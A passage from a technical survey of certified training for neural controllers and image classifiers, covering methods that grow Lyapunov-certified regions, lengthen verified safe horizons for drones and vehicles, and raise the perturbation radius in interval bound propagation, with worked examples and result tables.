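Even a T of 0.01 seconds helped. Further loss terms penalise deviations from Zubov's equation, values of V that are too high at the target, and values of V other than 1 on the edge of a box twice the current size. Li and colleagues train the controller by holding V fixed and adjusting the control actions so that V falls faster.

The final proof relies on the Lyapunov inequality and does not use Zubov's equation. If the network solves Zubov's equation badly, the certified region may be small or nonexistent, but that error cannot make the certificate false.

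### Sampling on both sides of the boundary

Training states have to come from both inside and outside the current estimate. If they all come from outside, the level set may collapse toward the target. If they all come from inside, nothing in the data encourages it to grow. In two dimensions, random sampling from a well-chosen box gives a reasonable mix, but in four dimensions it almost never produces a state inside the estimate.

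Li and colleagues get the mix by starting from random points and moving them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts each point in the direction that most reduces a chosen loss while keeping it within the allowed set. One batch uses the loss max(0, V(x) − c), which pulls points into the estimated region, and the other uses |V(x) − 1|, which pushes them to where the network predicts the system will not recover. Both batches depend on the current network, so the samples shift as the estimate changes.

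### Growing the box

Every so often, the algorithm updates the box Ω:

1. Draw starting states from the current estimate V ≤ c.
2. Simulate the controller from each one and keep the trajectories that converge.
3. In each dimension, find the lowest and highest values that these trajectories reach.
4. Make these the sides of the new box, and enlarge it by a factor β.

Trajectories are a better guide to the size of the box than starting states, because a system may move away from the target before it returns. Suppose a pendulum starts within a box that allows speeds up to 1, swings through a speed of 3 and then settles. Any level set that contains its starting state must also contain the faster states it passes through, so the training box has to include them. With β = 1.2, the new box would allow speeds up to 3.6. Without multiplying by β, the box would never grow for simple systems whose trajectories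 head straight for the target. If no trajectory converges for many iterations, Li and colleagues enlarge the box by hand.

In one cartpole run, the box grew from ±0.4 in every dimension to ±4.8, ±3.6, ±13.2 and ±13.2. For a double integrator, a point mass that the controller pushes along a line, it grew from ±1 in both dimensions to ±27.6 and ±9.6. Li and colleagues chose most of the starting boxes fairly arbitrarily, which suggests that the method doesn't need a carefully tuned one.

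The box is only the region from which training samples are drawn. A finite number of simulated trajectories started inside it and returned, but the next gradient step may change the controller so that they no longer do. The update doesn't require a new controller to pass any test, and it keeps no earlier version to revert to. As Li and colleagues write it, the algorithm recomputes the box from the latest trajectories each time, so the box could shrink if the controller got worse.

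### Removing counterexamples

In the second stage, PGD now searches the estimated region for states that violate the Lyapunov condition because V fails to fall, and training adjusts both networks to remove these violations. The algorithm keeps a limited list of the worst violations and stops when it has found none for a set number of rounds. A penalty keeps V near 1 at the edge of the box and near its earlier value at the target, so that removing violations in one place does not distort the level sets elsewhere.

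Repairs like these need a good starting point. In *Accelerating Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control using Fulfillment Priority Logic*, Abdelgawad, El Mabsout and colleagues found that a good start also helped on easier problems with fixed domains. Training on sampled trajectories before starting an exact loop of verification and repair cut total training time for a pendulum from about 34 minutes to under 2. The loop also succeeded from a random start on their systems, but much more slowly.

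### The final check

Only now does the verifier α,β-CROWN check the result. It has to prove two statements for levels c₁ < c₂:

- V falls at every state in the box where V lies between c₁ and c₂.
- At every state on the edge of the box where V is at most c₂, the system moves inward.

Together these imply that every trajectory that starts in the box with V ≤ c₂ reaches the smaller set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and never leaves it. The proof does not establish what happens inside the smaller set. The check has to exclude this set because V is not exactly zero at the target and small violations nearby are unavoidable. For one cartpole controller, the excluded set takes up 0.003% of the region's volume, but in four dimensions a set of the same shape with 0.003% of the volume is still about 7% as wide. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) covers the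 area near the target with a separate proof based on a linear approximation.

In continuous time, the verifier must bound ∇V(x) · f(x), a sum of products in which both factors vary with x. Linear bounds on such products are loose. Li and colleagues derived tighter bounds for the derivatives of the network's activation functions, which helped in low dimensions.

The verifier can also adjust the levels while it runs. When it finds a counterexample, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ just enough to exclude that state. The pieces it has already proved stay proved, because the condition now has to hold on a narrower band. The box grows during training, before anything is proved, and the band can only shrink once verification begins.

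The target must also be a resting state of the controlled system. Li and colleagues build this into the controller, so that its output at the target is always the thrust needed to stay there. They found that the released controllers of an earlier continuous-time method did not meet this requirement. One applied a control of 0.37 at the target of the double integrator, where the correct value is 0, so its certificate was invalid.

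### Three grades of evidence

Li and colleagues test each controller in three ways. The weakest test simulates trajectories from random states in the estimated region and checks that they converge. The next uses a strong PGD search for violations of the Lyapunov condition. The strongest is a formal proof by α,β-CROWN. In higher dimensions, they have to rely on the weaker tests.

| System | State dimensions | Best baseline | Li and colleagues | Ratio | Strongest test passed |
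|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 303 | 2.3 | Formal proof |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | 2.9 | Formal proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | 3.8 | Formal proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | 6.0 | Formal proof |
| Path tracking, tight steering limit | 2 | 14.9 | 73.8 | 5.0 | Formal proof |
| Path tracking, loose steering limit | 2 | 24.1 | 122 | 5.1 | Formal proof |
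| Cartpole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | 330 | Formal proof |
| PVTOL aircraft | 6 | 49.9 | 19,100 | 380 | PGD search |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 6.6 million | 150,000 | PGD search |
| Ducted fan | 6 | none | 43,100 | – | PGD search |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | – | Sampled trajectories |

The sizes are average areas or volumes in state space. PVTOL stands for planar vertical take-off and landing. Li and colleagues summarise their gains as 5 to 150,000 times, although three of the gains on two-dimensional systems are below 5. All their runs passed the test in the last column, whereas several baselines failed on some runs.

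The largest gain with a formal proof is 330-fold, for the cartpole, and that proof took about 21 hours. The baseline volume of 0.93 comes from an earlier version of Shi and colleagues' method, which succeeded in only one run out of five. They have since reported 1.35, which would reduce the gain to about 230-fold. The baseline was also limited to a box with a volume of 16, so even a region that filled the box would have been 19 times smaller than the new one. It is unclear how well the baseline would do with a larger box.

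The gains of 380 and 150,000 depend on the PGD search. They also look larger as volumes than they would as distances, because a six-dimensional region with 150,000 times the volume is about 7 times as wide in each direction. The result varied a lot between runs, with a mean of 6.6 million and a standard deviation of 4.7 million.

The one formal result for the 2D quadrotor is that trajectories cannot leave the set V ≤ 0.2, which α,β-CROWN proved by checking a very thin band just outside the set. This does not prove that trajectories converge to the target. The set is also smaller than the estimated region, which extends to V = 0.89 in one example.

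A PGD search can easily miss a violation. On the 12-dimensional quadrotor, Li and colleagues often found new counterexamples by searching longer and from more starting points, even after a long second stage, so the Lyapunov condition often fails somewhere in the estimated region. More than a million sampled trajectories all converged. This is good evidence that the controller works from most starting states and might support a statistical bound, but it does not certify any region.

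### What the ablations test

Li and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing them one at a time for the cartpole and the 2D quadrotor. No run passed any of the three tests when they replaced the guided samples with random ones, or when they skipped the first stage and trained only on counterexamples.

With the first stage alone, every run passed the trajectory test and none passed the other two. So when the box finishes growing, the controller already works about as well as simulation can measure, but it has no certificate. The second stage improves performance in simulation only slightly, but it makes a proof possible, at least for the cartpole.

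All three variants kept the growing box, so the ablations do not isolate its effect. The best evidence that growing the box helps is indirect. Several final regions are larger than the entire boxes the baselines used.

### Alternating between certificate and controller

*Neural Lyapunov Redesign* (Mehrjou, Ghavamzadeh and Schölkopf, 2021) had earlier grown the region itself instead of a box. Its algorithm first holds the controller fixed and estimates the controller's region of attraction. It samples states outside the current level set V < c, up to V = γc. If γ = 4 and V is roughly quadratic, the samples reach about twice as far from the target as the level set does. The algorithm simulates a trajectory from each sample and labels the sample stable if the trajectory enters the level set. It then trains V to separate stable from unstable samples, searches for the largest suitable c, and repeats.

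Next it holds V fixed and changes the controller. It simulates from states in the gap and inside the region, and adjusts the controller to lower V at the end of each trajectory, with extra weight on the trajectories that ended outside. Long simulations can be a problem, because a stable trajectory ends so close to the target that V is almost flat and gives hardly any gradient, and an unstable one may diverge.

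The old region is a useful starting point for the new one only if a small change in the controller causes only a small change in the region. Mehrjou and colleagues prove that this condition holds, under some further assumptions, for systems whose resting states are all clearly stable or clearly unstable. They also limit how far each update can move the controller's parameters.

On a simulated pendulum, the region grew to 35.68% of a test rectangle after seven controller updates. It reached 27.50% with Richards and colleagues' older method for estimating the region. The controller was a standard linear one with upper and lower limits on its output, and training changed only those limits. Much of the growth therefore probably came from letting the controller push harder. Mehrjou and colleagues left larger systems to future work.

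Mehrjou and colleagues say their method improves the controller while the system is running. But some samples in the gap are unstable by design, and a real pendulum would fall on each of them. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoided this by taking every measurement inside the certified region. Mehrjou and colleagues also set c with a line search rather than a neural network verifier, so their estimate is weaker evidence than a proof.

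### Training on certified bounds

A network can satisfy the Lyapunov condition and still be hard to verify. The small example network from earlier has a true maximum of 1, but simple bound propagation gives an upper bound of 2. If the output must stay below 1.5, a search for counterexamples finds none to train on, yet the verifier still has to split the input set. Shi and colleagues train on the bound instead, which is possible because the bound is a differentiable function of the weights. In this example, the bound exceeds the limit by 0.5, and training with their loss would adjust the weights until the bound fell to 1.5.

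Bounds over a whole box of states would be far too loose to train on, so the method, CT-BaB, divides the box into many small ones and treats each as a training example. After each pass through the data, it takes every small box whose bound still allows a violation and halves it along the dimension that reduces the loss most. The division therefore becomes finer only in the hard areas, and the outer box never changes. For the 2D quadrotor, the number of small boxes grew from 46,336 to about 29 million.

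Training also needs a loss term that keeps the region large. Without it, the network could satisfy the condition by making V high almost everywhere, which would shrink the certified region to nearly nothing. The term penalises the network when too few random states fall inside the level set. The required share was 60 to 90% for the two-dimensional systems and 10% for the others.

At the end of training, 95.6% of the quadrotor's small boxes passed without further splitting. This does not give a guarantee for 95.6% of the states, because a trajectory that starts in a proved box can enter an unproved one. During training, a weight update may also cause a box that passed earlier to fail. The guarantee holds only after α,β-CROWN has split the remaining boxes and proved all of them.

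That final proof succeeded for every system Shi and colleagues tested. The certified quadrotor region has a volume of 54.4, compared with 3.29 for the previous best method. The proof took 49 seconds when the verifier started from the boxes produced in training. They also certified an eight-dimensional problem in which a quadrotor has to estimate its state from four lidar distances. The certified region for this problem is 164 times as large as the previous best, but it covers only about 0.1% of the box.

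The two groups' quadrotor results are therefore hard to rank. Li and colleagues have an estimated region of size 6.6 million, in which a search found no violations, while Shi and colleagues have a proved region of size 54.4. Shi and colleagues work in discrete time, where the condition compares V at one step with V at the next and avoids the products that make continuous-time bounds loose. One could try to combine the methods by training on certified bounds in a growing box, but the number of small boxes might become a problem.

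### Verifying ring by ring after training

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, expand the verified region only after training. They train a controller and a Lyapunov function V on a fixed square and prove that V falls throughout the square, except in a small neighbourhood of the target. Then they freeze both networks and verify successive square rings around the original square until verification fails on a ring or they reach a preset limit.

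Each new ring needs its own proof, but the area inside it does not need to be proved again because neither network has changed. If the expansion stops early, the certificate is still valid out to the last ring that was proved. However, the region cannot grow past what the frozen controller can handle.

The certified region is a sublevel set of V, made up of the states in the verified square where V is below a threshold. The threshold is the lowest value of V in a shell just outside the square, wide enough to contain every state outside the square that the system could reach from inside it in one step. A trajectory that starts in the certified region cannot leave the square, because it would have to land in the shell, where V is at least the threshold, and V decreases at every step from inside the square.

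A badly shaped V wastes most of the square. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore tested several network structures, including one that keeps V between two multiples of the squared distance from the target:

(μ²/2)‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ (ν²/2)‖x‖².

If the verified square extends a distance d from the target, V is at least μ²d²/2 everywhere outside it, so the certified region must contain a disc of radius (μ/ν)d. With μ = 0.5, the radius is a quarter of d when ν = 2 and half of d when ν = 1. In single runs on the pendulum, lowering ν from 2 to 1 raised the expanded area from 558 to 1,511. According to the paper, limits that are too tight may leave the network unable to represent any valid Lyapunov function.

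The experiments were small. Both systems, a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle, have two state dimensions. The controller has 177 parameters, and the Lyapunov networks have between 321 and 342. With ν = 2, the pendulum's certified area rose from 132 to 821 on average over five runs. The expansion took 137 of the 259 seconds in total. The mean and spread of the final squares imply that four of the five runs reached the preset limit of 30, so these regions might have grown further without it.

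For the vehicle, the same structure went from 13.6 to 24.2 in 22 seconds. A plain quadratic function did better, going from 12.1 to 55.8 in 35 seconds. A more flexible certificate evidently does not always hold up best outside the training region.

### The pendulum under different methods

Three of the methods used essentially the same pendulum, with a motor limit of about 6 newton metres, which allows a rough comparison.

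| Method | What grows | When a proof exists | Certified area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Number of small boxes inside a fixed square | After training | 505 |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Verified square, with frozen networks | After training, then after every ring | 821 |
| Li and colleagues | Training box | After training | 2,947 |

The first two results are for discrete time steps and the third is for continuous time, so the proofs are not interchangeable. The areas also overstate the practical differences. All three models treat the upright position after a full turn as a different state from the target, so a controller's area grows if it can unwind the pendulum from several turns away. The square that Shi and colleagues use covers speeds up to 12 radians per second and angles up to almost two turns. The part within half a turn of upright has an area of only 151, so in at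 least 70% of their certified area, the pendulum starts more than half a turn away.

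## Lengthening the number of steps verified as safe

A drone flying between obstacles must reach its target without hitting anything. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train neural controllers that provably avoid unsafe states for the first K steps from every state in a chosen starting region. Training starts with one step and works up to K, so the guarantee grows to cover more steps.

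### Why long horizons are hard

Take a system with a single state x and a controller that moves it halfway to zero at every step:

x′ = x + a, with a = −0.5x.

If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies within about ±0.001 after ten steps. But interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, adds the range of a, −0.5 to 0.5, to the range of x and gets ±1.5 after one step. That sum combines x = 1 with a = 0.5, although the controller outputs a = 0.5 only at x = −1. Every step repeats this error, so the bound grows 1.5-fold each time and reaches about ±58 after ten steps. If there were an obstacle at x = 2, the proof would fail at the second step.

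Linear relaxations avoid this by expressing each quantity as a linear function of the starting state. Substituting a = −0.5x gives x′ = 0.5x, so the state after ten steps is exactly x/1024. But as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop*, these relaxations are exact only for the linear parts of a system. At each nonlinear part, the verifier must enclose a curve or bend between straight lines.

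Most of the networks in this section get their nonlinearity from ReLU units, which compute max(0, x). A ReLU network could represent the same controller as

a = −0.5 max(0, x) + 0.5 max(0, −x).

For x between −r and r, the tightest pair of parallel lines around max(0, x) is x/2 and x/2 + r/2. With lines like these for both units, the verifier can only prove that x′ lies within ±0.75r, although the true range is ±0.5r. After ten steps the bound is ±0.056, about 58 times too wide. Tools such as α,β-CROWN can use different slopes for the upper and lower lines, which removes all the slack in this example but usually only some of it. The gap between the lines is proportional to r, so a loose bound at one step loosens the bound at the next.

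Exact calculation doesn't solve the problem of verifying more steps either. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the complexity of an exact reachable set grows with the number of ReLU units whose input could be positive or negative, and this number depends on how many time steps the analysis covers.

A verifier can bound the steps separately or jointly. Bounding them separately takes less computation. The verifier computes a box of possible states after each step and starts the next step from that box, which loses information about how the coordinates relate to each other. For example, if a system rotates a square by 45 degrees per step, the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square. After ten steps, the verifier's box is 32 times too wide. Bounding all ten steps jointly would give the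 exact answer, because rotation is linear. However, *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) identifies scalability as the main obstacle to joint analysis, which has to handle a copy of the controller and the dynamics for every step.

### Training one step further at a time

Wu and colleagues begin with a controller that they have trained with an ordinary safe reinforcement learning algorithm, which penalises violations but proves nothing. They divide the starting region into a grid of cells, with finer divisions along the dimensions that matter most for safety, such as position and angle. Phase k then has four steps:

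1. For each cell, compute a box that contains every state the system could be in after k steps.
2. Collect the cells whose boxes overlap the unsafe set.
3. Train the controller on these cells and check again, until no box overlaps or the budget of attempts runs out.
4. Store the cells whose boxes came close to the unsafe set in a buffer, labelled with k, and go on to phase k + 1.

The training loss is

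L = L_RL + λ (C_k(U) + Σ C_i(S_i)),

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, U contains the cells that failed at step k, and S_i contains the cells stored in phase i. The function C measures how far a box overlaps the unsafe set. For an obstacle between 2 and 3 on a line and a box from 1.5 to 2.2, it is (2.2 − 2)(3 − 1.5) = 0.3, and it falls to zero once the upper end of the box is at 2 or below. Since the box depends smoothly enough on the controller's weights, gradient descent can shrink it or move it away. A cell can fail because the controller is unsafe or because the bound is loose, and the loss works against both, much like the certified bounds that Shi and colleagues train on.

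Starting with short horizons helps because verifying k steps means bounding a network made of k copies of the controller and the dynamics. Bounds on a deep network are loose, and over a long horizon an untrained controller would probably produce boxes so large they overlap everything. By phase k, the controller has learned to keep the boxes for earlier steps small, so the new phase starts from a tighter set.

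Training for step 20 could make step 7 unsafe again. To reduce this risk, each cell in the buffer stays in the loss with its own step number. This doesn't eliminate the risk, because the buffer holds only cells that were close to a violation, and a large enough update could cause a violation in a cell that used to be far from one.

Over long horizons, even computing the loss takes a lot of computation, because training has to pass gradients back through every copy of the network, so Wu and colleagues cut the horizon into segments. The verifier bounds the steps within a segment jointly, encloses the result in a box and starts the next segment from that box. In the rotation example, two segments of five steps would give a set twice as wide as the true one, instead of 32 times as wide. Wu and colleagues also reuse information from earlier verification runs, since each update changes the controller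 only slightly.

### Separate controllers for the remaining cells

After the last phase, some starting cells may still lack a proof for all K steps. Wu and colleagues keep the controller for the cells where verification succeeded, fine-tune a copy on the others, and repeat. The starting state then determines which controller the system uses.

A new controller for the remaining cells cannot undo earlier progress, because it does not affect cells that use an old one. However, a fine-tuned controller may work for only a small part of the starting region, so a difficult task could need many of them.

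One controller was enough for the lane-following task, while the other four tasks used several. With one controller, Wu and colleagues could verify 97.6% of the starting region for a two-dimensional quadrotor among fixed obstacles, 96.9% for one among moving obstacles, and 74.7% for a three-dimensional quadrotor. Using several controllers raised all three figures to 100%.

### Results on five tasks

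Wu and colleagues compared their method with five safe reinforcement learning baselines. The table gives the number of steps verified as safe for the whole starting region.

| Task | State dimensions | Wu and colleagues | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Vehicle avoiding moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| 2D quadrotor, two obstacle settings | 6 | 50 in both | 14 and 8 |
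| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 15 | 4 |

The number of verified steps increases tenfold for lane following and between about 3.6-fold and 6-fold for the other tasks. A baseline verified for 8 steps may also be safe at the ninth, because the baselines were not trained for tight bounds and the verifier may have been unable to prove more. In simulated runs of 500 steps, the new controllers were safe every time in all five tasks, and none of the baselines matched this.

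Safety reduced the reward in lane following, where the verified controller earned 214 and the baselines up to 383. The reward at each step is higher the closer the car is to the middle of the lane and to its target speed, so the verified controller is considerably worse at the task itself, perhaps because cautious driving keeps the boxes small.

### What the verified steps cover

As with Li and colleagues' method, the guarantee comes from a final verification, here of the finished controllers over all K steps. Completing the curriculum is not enough, because a phase can use up its budget with some cells still unverified, and later phases can undo what earlier ones achieved. Wu and colleagues state that the controller from the curriculum is not necessarily safe for K steps, and their published code marks the file name of any controller that was not fully verified at its step.

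The proof applies to a neural network that imitates the dynamics. These networks have only two layers of 6 to 16 units each, and a real quadrotor will deviate from them a little at every step. If an engineer can bound the deviation, the verifier can add it to each box. In the halving example, an error of up to 0.1 per step would keep the set from shrinking below about ±0.2. For a system that magnifies errors, the added width would grow with the horizon. The proof also covers only the moments at which the model computes a state, so a fast vehicle might pass through a thin obstacle between two such moments.

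The quadrotor models use a time step of 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps cover one second of flight and 15 steps cover 0.3 seconds. Even 0.3 seconds tests the controller, because the three-dimensional task starts 0.05 to 0.25 units above an obstacle that represents the ground. If these units are metres, a quadrotor at rest with its motors off would hit the obstacle in 0.1 to 0.23 seconds, so the controller must actively keep the drone in the air to pass. From step 16 on, the only evidence that the controller keeps working comes from the 500-step simulations.

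### Proofs without a time limit

The usual alternative is to prove that a set of states is invariant, meaning that one step from anywhere in the set ends in the set again. If the set contains the starting region and no unsafe states, the system is safe forever. As with a Lyapunov level set, the verifier only has to check a single step, so the bounds don't accumulate slack over many steps.

Such a set is hard to find. It must contain the starting states, and the controller must be able to keep the system inside it from every point, including points the system would never visit in practice. Moving obstacles make this harder, since a position that is safe now may be unsafe when an obstacle arrives. Wu and colleagues argue that invariance has proved extremely hard to use beyond the simplest dynamics. They accept a weaker guarantee because they can obtain it on more difficult tasks.

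Others continue to work on invariance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training a controller and verifying a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses a program logic that can prove a control envelope, a set of permitted actions, safe for unlimited time. A neural network verifier can then check that the controller stays within the envelope. These approaches shift the difficulty to the certificate or the envelope. Marzari and colleagues note that learned certificates themselves need verification, which brings back the scaling problems of verification.

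A safety proof for a fixed number of steps can also extend to all later steps. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) compute boxes of reachable states in every training iteration and penalise boxes that are large or overlap obstacles. Another loss term penalises changes in the box between consecutive steps late in the trajectory. For a simple wheeled vehicle, the box at step 23 was inside the box at step 22, so the system can never leave the step-22 box once it is there.

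This argument about unlimited time works only because the verifier computed the box for step 23 from the whole box for step 22. This step-by-step method takes less computation than bounding all 23 steps jointly, but it gives looser bounds. Joint bounding would not support the argument, because the last box would cover only states that the system can reach from the starting region, and other points in the box for step 22 might lead outside it.

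The invariant set is about 5.5 units long in one direction, while the goal region is 1 unit across, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal but not that it stays at the goal. Chaudhury and colleagues also train for the full horizon from the beginning, with 24 steps in one vehicle task and 20 for a six-dimensional quadrotor model. They warn that penalties in the loss do not ensure safety, and suggest that where training is not enough, different starting regions could have separate controllers, as in the work of Wu and colleagues.

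### Repairing the controller at the step that fails

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, extend the horizon one step at a time without retraining. Their controllers divide the state space into finitely many cells and choose one fixed action per cell. The algorithm, ReachECO, can therefore change the action in one cell without changing the others. This is impossible with an ordinary network, because changing one weight may affect the output everywhere.

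ReachECO computes reachable boxes step by step. If a box leads to an unsafe state, the algorithm tries other actions in that cell. If none helps, for example because a car is already moving too fast to brake in time, it goes back one step and looks for a sequence of two safe actions, then back another step for a sequence of three, and so on. Different repairs can require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver searches for one assignment that satisfies them all. Verification then resumes from the earliest step that the change could affect. Kresse and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of cells and actions, this procedure always ends, either with a certified controller or with the answer "unknown".

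If the boxes at some step all lie within the boxes of the step before, the horizon becomes infinite. This happened for all five controllers in a cruise control task with two state dimensions, where a car must not hit the vehicle in front. The starting states covered about 96% of the region from which braking can still prevent a collision. Repair and verification took about 19 seconds when the algorithm was given only the collision states and tried only full braking as a repair. The controllers' average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. When Kresse and colleagues instead fine-tuned the original controllers with an existing reinforcement learning method, none of the resulting controllers was completely safe, even in simulation.

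In a spacecraft docking task, three controllers were certified as safe until docking, which took more than 850 steps. Before repair, one was safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs from the starting region. Repairing it changed 3,309 cells, fewer than 0.001% of the total, and the whole process took a little over an hour. Another controller needed no repair. The proof assumes that a spacecraft is safe once it reaches the goal region.

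A failed proof can be hard to interpret, as a third task shows. A car's controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, yet verification failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained a certificate. Simulated cars almost never visit some of the changed cells, so the original controller may have had a rare fault, or the bounds may have been too loose to show that it was safe.

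The systems are still small. Searching through sequences of actions takes a lot of computation when the sequences are long, and Kresse and colleagues call higher-dimensional systems the most important remaining challenge.

### How far newer verifiers reach

Better verifiers could verify more steps without any change to training. Akinwande and colleagues treat the whole run, with all its copies of the controller and dynamics, as one large network. Their tool, CLIPPER, keeps linear bounds across time steps when simple boxes are too loose, and can split the set of states in the middle of a run as well as at the start. With the same number of pieces, splitting in the middle gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume on two benchmarks. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the states that the system can reach with an estimate of the states from which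 it gets to the goal.

CLIPPER proved six of the eight benchmark properties that appear to be true. The other two concerned a 12-dimensional quadrotor over 50 steps and a four-dimensional docking task over 40 steps, and neither CLIPPER nor any of the five other tools in the comparison could settle them. Verifying 15 steps for a 12-dimensional quadrotor, as Wu and colleagues did for their own, therefore still seems a good result.

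In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) handle far more dimensions. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state dimensions in total, they computed reachable sets over 100 steps in about 0.2 seconds. In the position dimensions, these sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range of 100,000 sampled trajectories. The sets bound where the swarm can go but don't prove that it avoids obstacles, though a planner can use such bounds to keep it clear of them.

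Shen and Chou also train with a horizon curriculum, which starts with predictions one step ahead and gradually lengthens them, while the uncertainty about the starting state shrinks from a large initial value to the intended one. They found that training for a long horizon and a large uncertainty together could become unstable, because the reachable sets early in training were enormous.

The computed sets are still too loose over longer horizons. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon fivefold for a single quadrotor with a neural controller, 42% of the test cases produced sets of infinite volume. Among the rest, the median set had about 19 times the volume of the sampled one. Splitting the starting set reduced the share of infinite sets to 24% and the median to about 6 times the sampled volume. The guarantees also hold only for the learned dynamics, and Shen and Chou suggest adding statistically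 calibrated error bounds to cover the difference from the real system.

The docking results suggest that the controller can matter as much as the verifier. No tool in CLIPPER's comparison could determine whether the benchmark's own controller was safe for 40 steps, whereas Kresse and colleagues certified more than 850 steps from a larger starting region, using controllers built from discrete cells. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two studies model time differently and prove somewhat different properties, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a twentyfold gap in the number of steps.

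## Raising the size of input changes an image classifier must withstand

An image classifier makes one decision per picture, so its guarantee has no time horizon to lengthen. Training can instead widen the guarantee by raising the perturbation radius ε, the largest change to an input that the guarantee covers. With ε = 2/255, each colour value in the picture may rise or fall by at most 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Photos in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so up to 5³⁰⁷² different images lie within this radius of one photo, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

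As with controllers, a search of this box can miss a mistake. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten eight for which a PGD search with 200 steps and ten restarts found no mistake, but an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two. Their method instead trains the classifier on a provable bound and raises ε gradually from zero.

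### The box around an image

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies the simple bound propagation from the earlier examples to the box of all images within ε of the original. When a layer computes Wx + b, a box with centre μ and half-width r becomes a box with

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. A ReLU unit is simpler, because one can apply it to the two ends of each interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

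Take an image with two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and a network with two scores:

cat = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), dog = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂).

Before the ReLU, the centres are 1.0 and 0.2. With ε = 0.1, both half-widths are (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3, so the cat value lies between 0.7 and 1.3 and the dog value between −0.1 and 0.5. The ReLU raises −0.1 to 0. If the picture shows a cat, the worst case pairs the lowest cat score with the highest dog score, which gives a margin of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The margin is positive, so no permitted change can make the classifier label the cat as a dog.

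With ε = 0.15, IBP's worst-case margin is 0.55 − 0.65 = −0.1, so the proof fails. The network still classifies every image in the box correctly, with a true margin of at least 0.5. IBP's bound is too low because it subtracts the highest dog score from the lowest cat score, and these occur at different images.

Most networks end in a linear layer that turns hidden values into scores. Gowal and colleagues bound the difference between two scores without first bounding each score, so a hidden unit's uncertainty cancels if the unit adds the same amount to both.

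### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises a loss that, for two classes, equals ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin of the correct class. IBP training puts the worst-case margin into the same formula. In the example, the loss is 0.37 for the unchanged picture, 0.60 at ε = 0.1 and 0.74 at ε = 0.15. With more classes, the formula uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for each of the others. The full loss is

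L = κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss).

Gowal and colleagues start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then lower κ to 1/2 and raise ε to its target. When ε is zero, the two losses are equal, so the run begins as ordinary training.

As with CT-BaB's bounds for controllers, gradient descent can reduce this loss by making the network more robust or by tightening the bound. Suppose training changed the example to cat = x₁ + x₂ and dog = 0. The margin would be the same as before wherever both original scores were positive, but IBP would now compute the worst case exactly and certify the picture at ε = 0.15.

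*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines tightness as the width of the smallest box that contains all outputs, divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. The margin in the first example has a tightness of 1/3. For an untrained two-layer linear network with random weights and 500 hidden units, the expected tightness is about 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide. This factor grows exponentially with depth, and the paper's formula puts it above 5,000 for six layers with the same number of units.

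If training starts at the full ε, the network can easily shrink these boxes by ignoring the input, since a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. Starting with a small ε keeps the worst-case loss close to the ordinary loss, which gives the network time to learn the classes and tighten its bounds.

### When ε rises too fast

For CIFAR-10, the original schedule took 150 epochs (passes through the training images) to raise ε. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) tested whether ε could be raised faster. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training failed to converge when ε rose 2.5 times as fast toward 0.4, and the boxes in the hidden layers never reached a stable size.

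They also found a failure at the original speed. On CIFAR-10 with a target of 4/255, ordinary error quickly fell to about 20%, but verified error, the share of test images for which the bounds do not prove a correct answer, stayed at 100% for over 100 epochs. This was their own reimplementation of the method, but it suggests that a slow schedule does not always prevent a stall.

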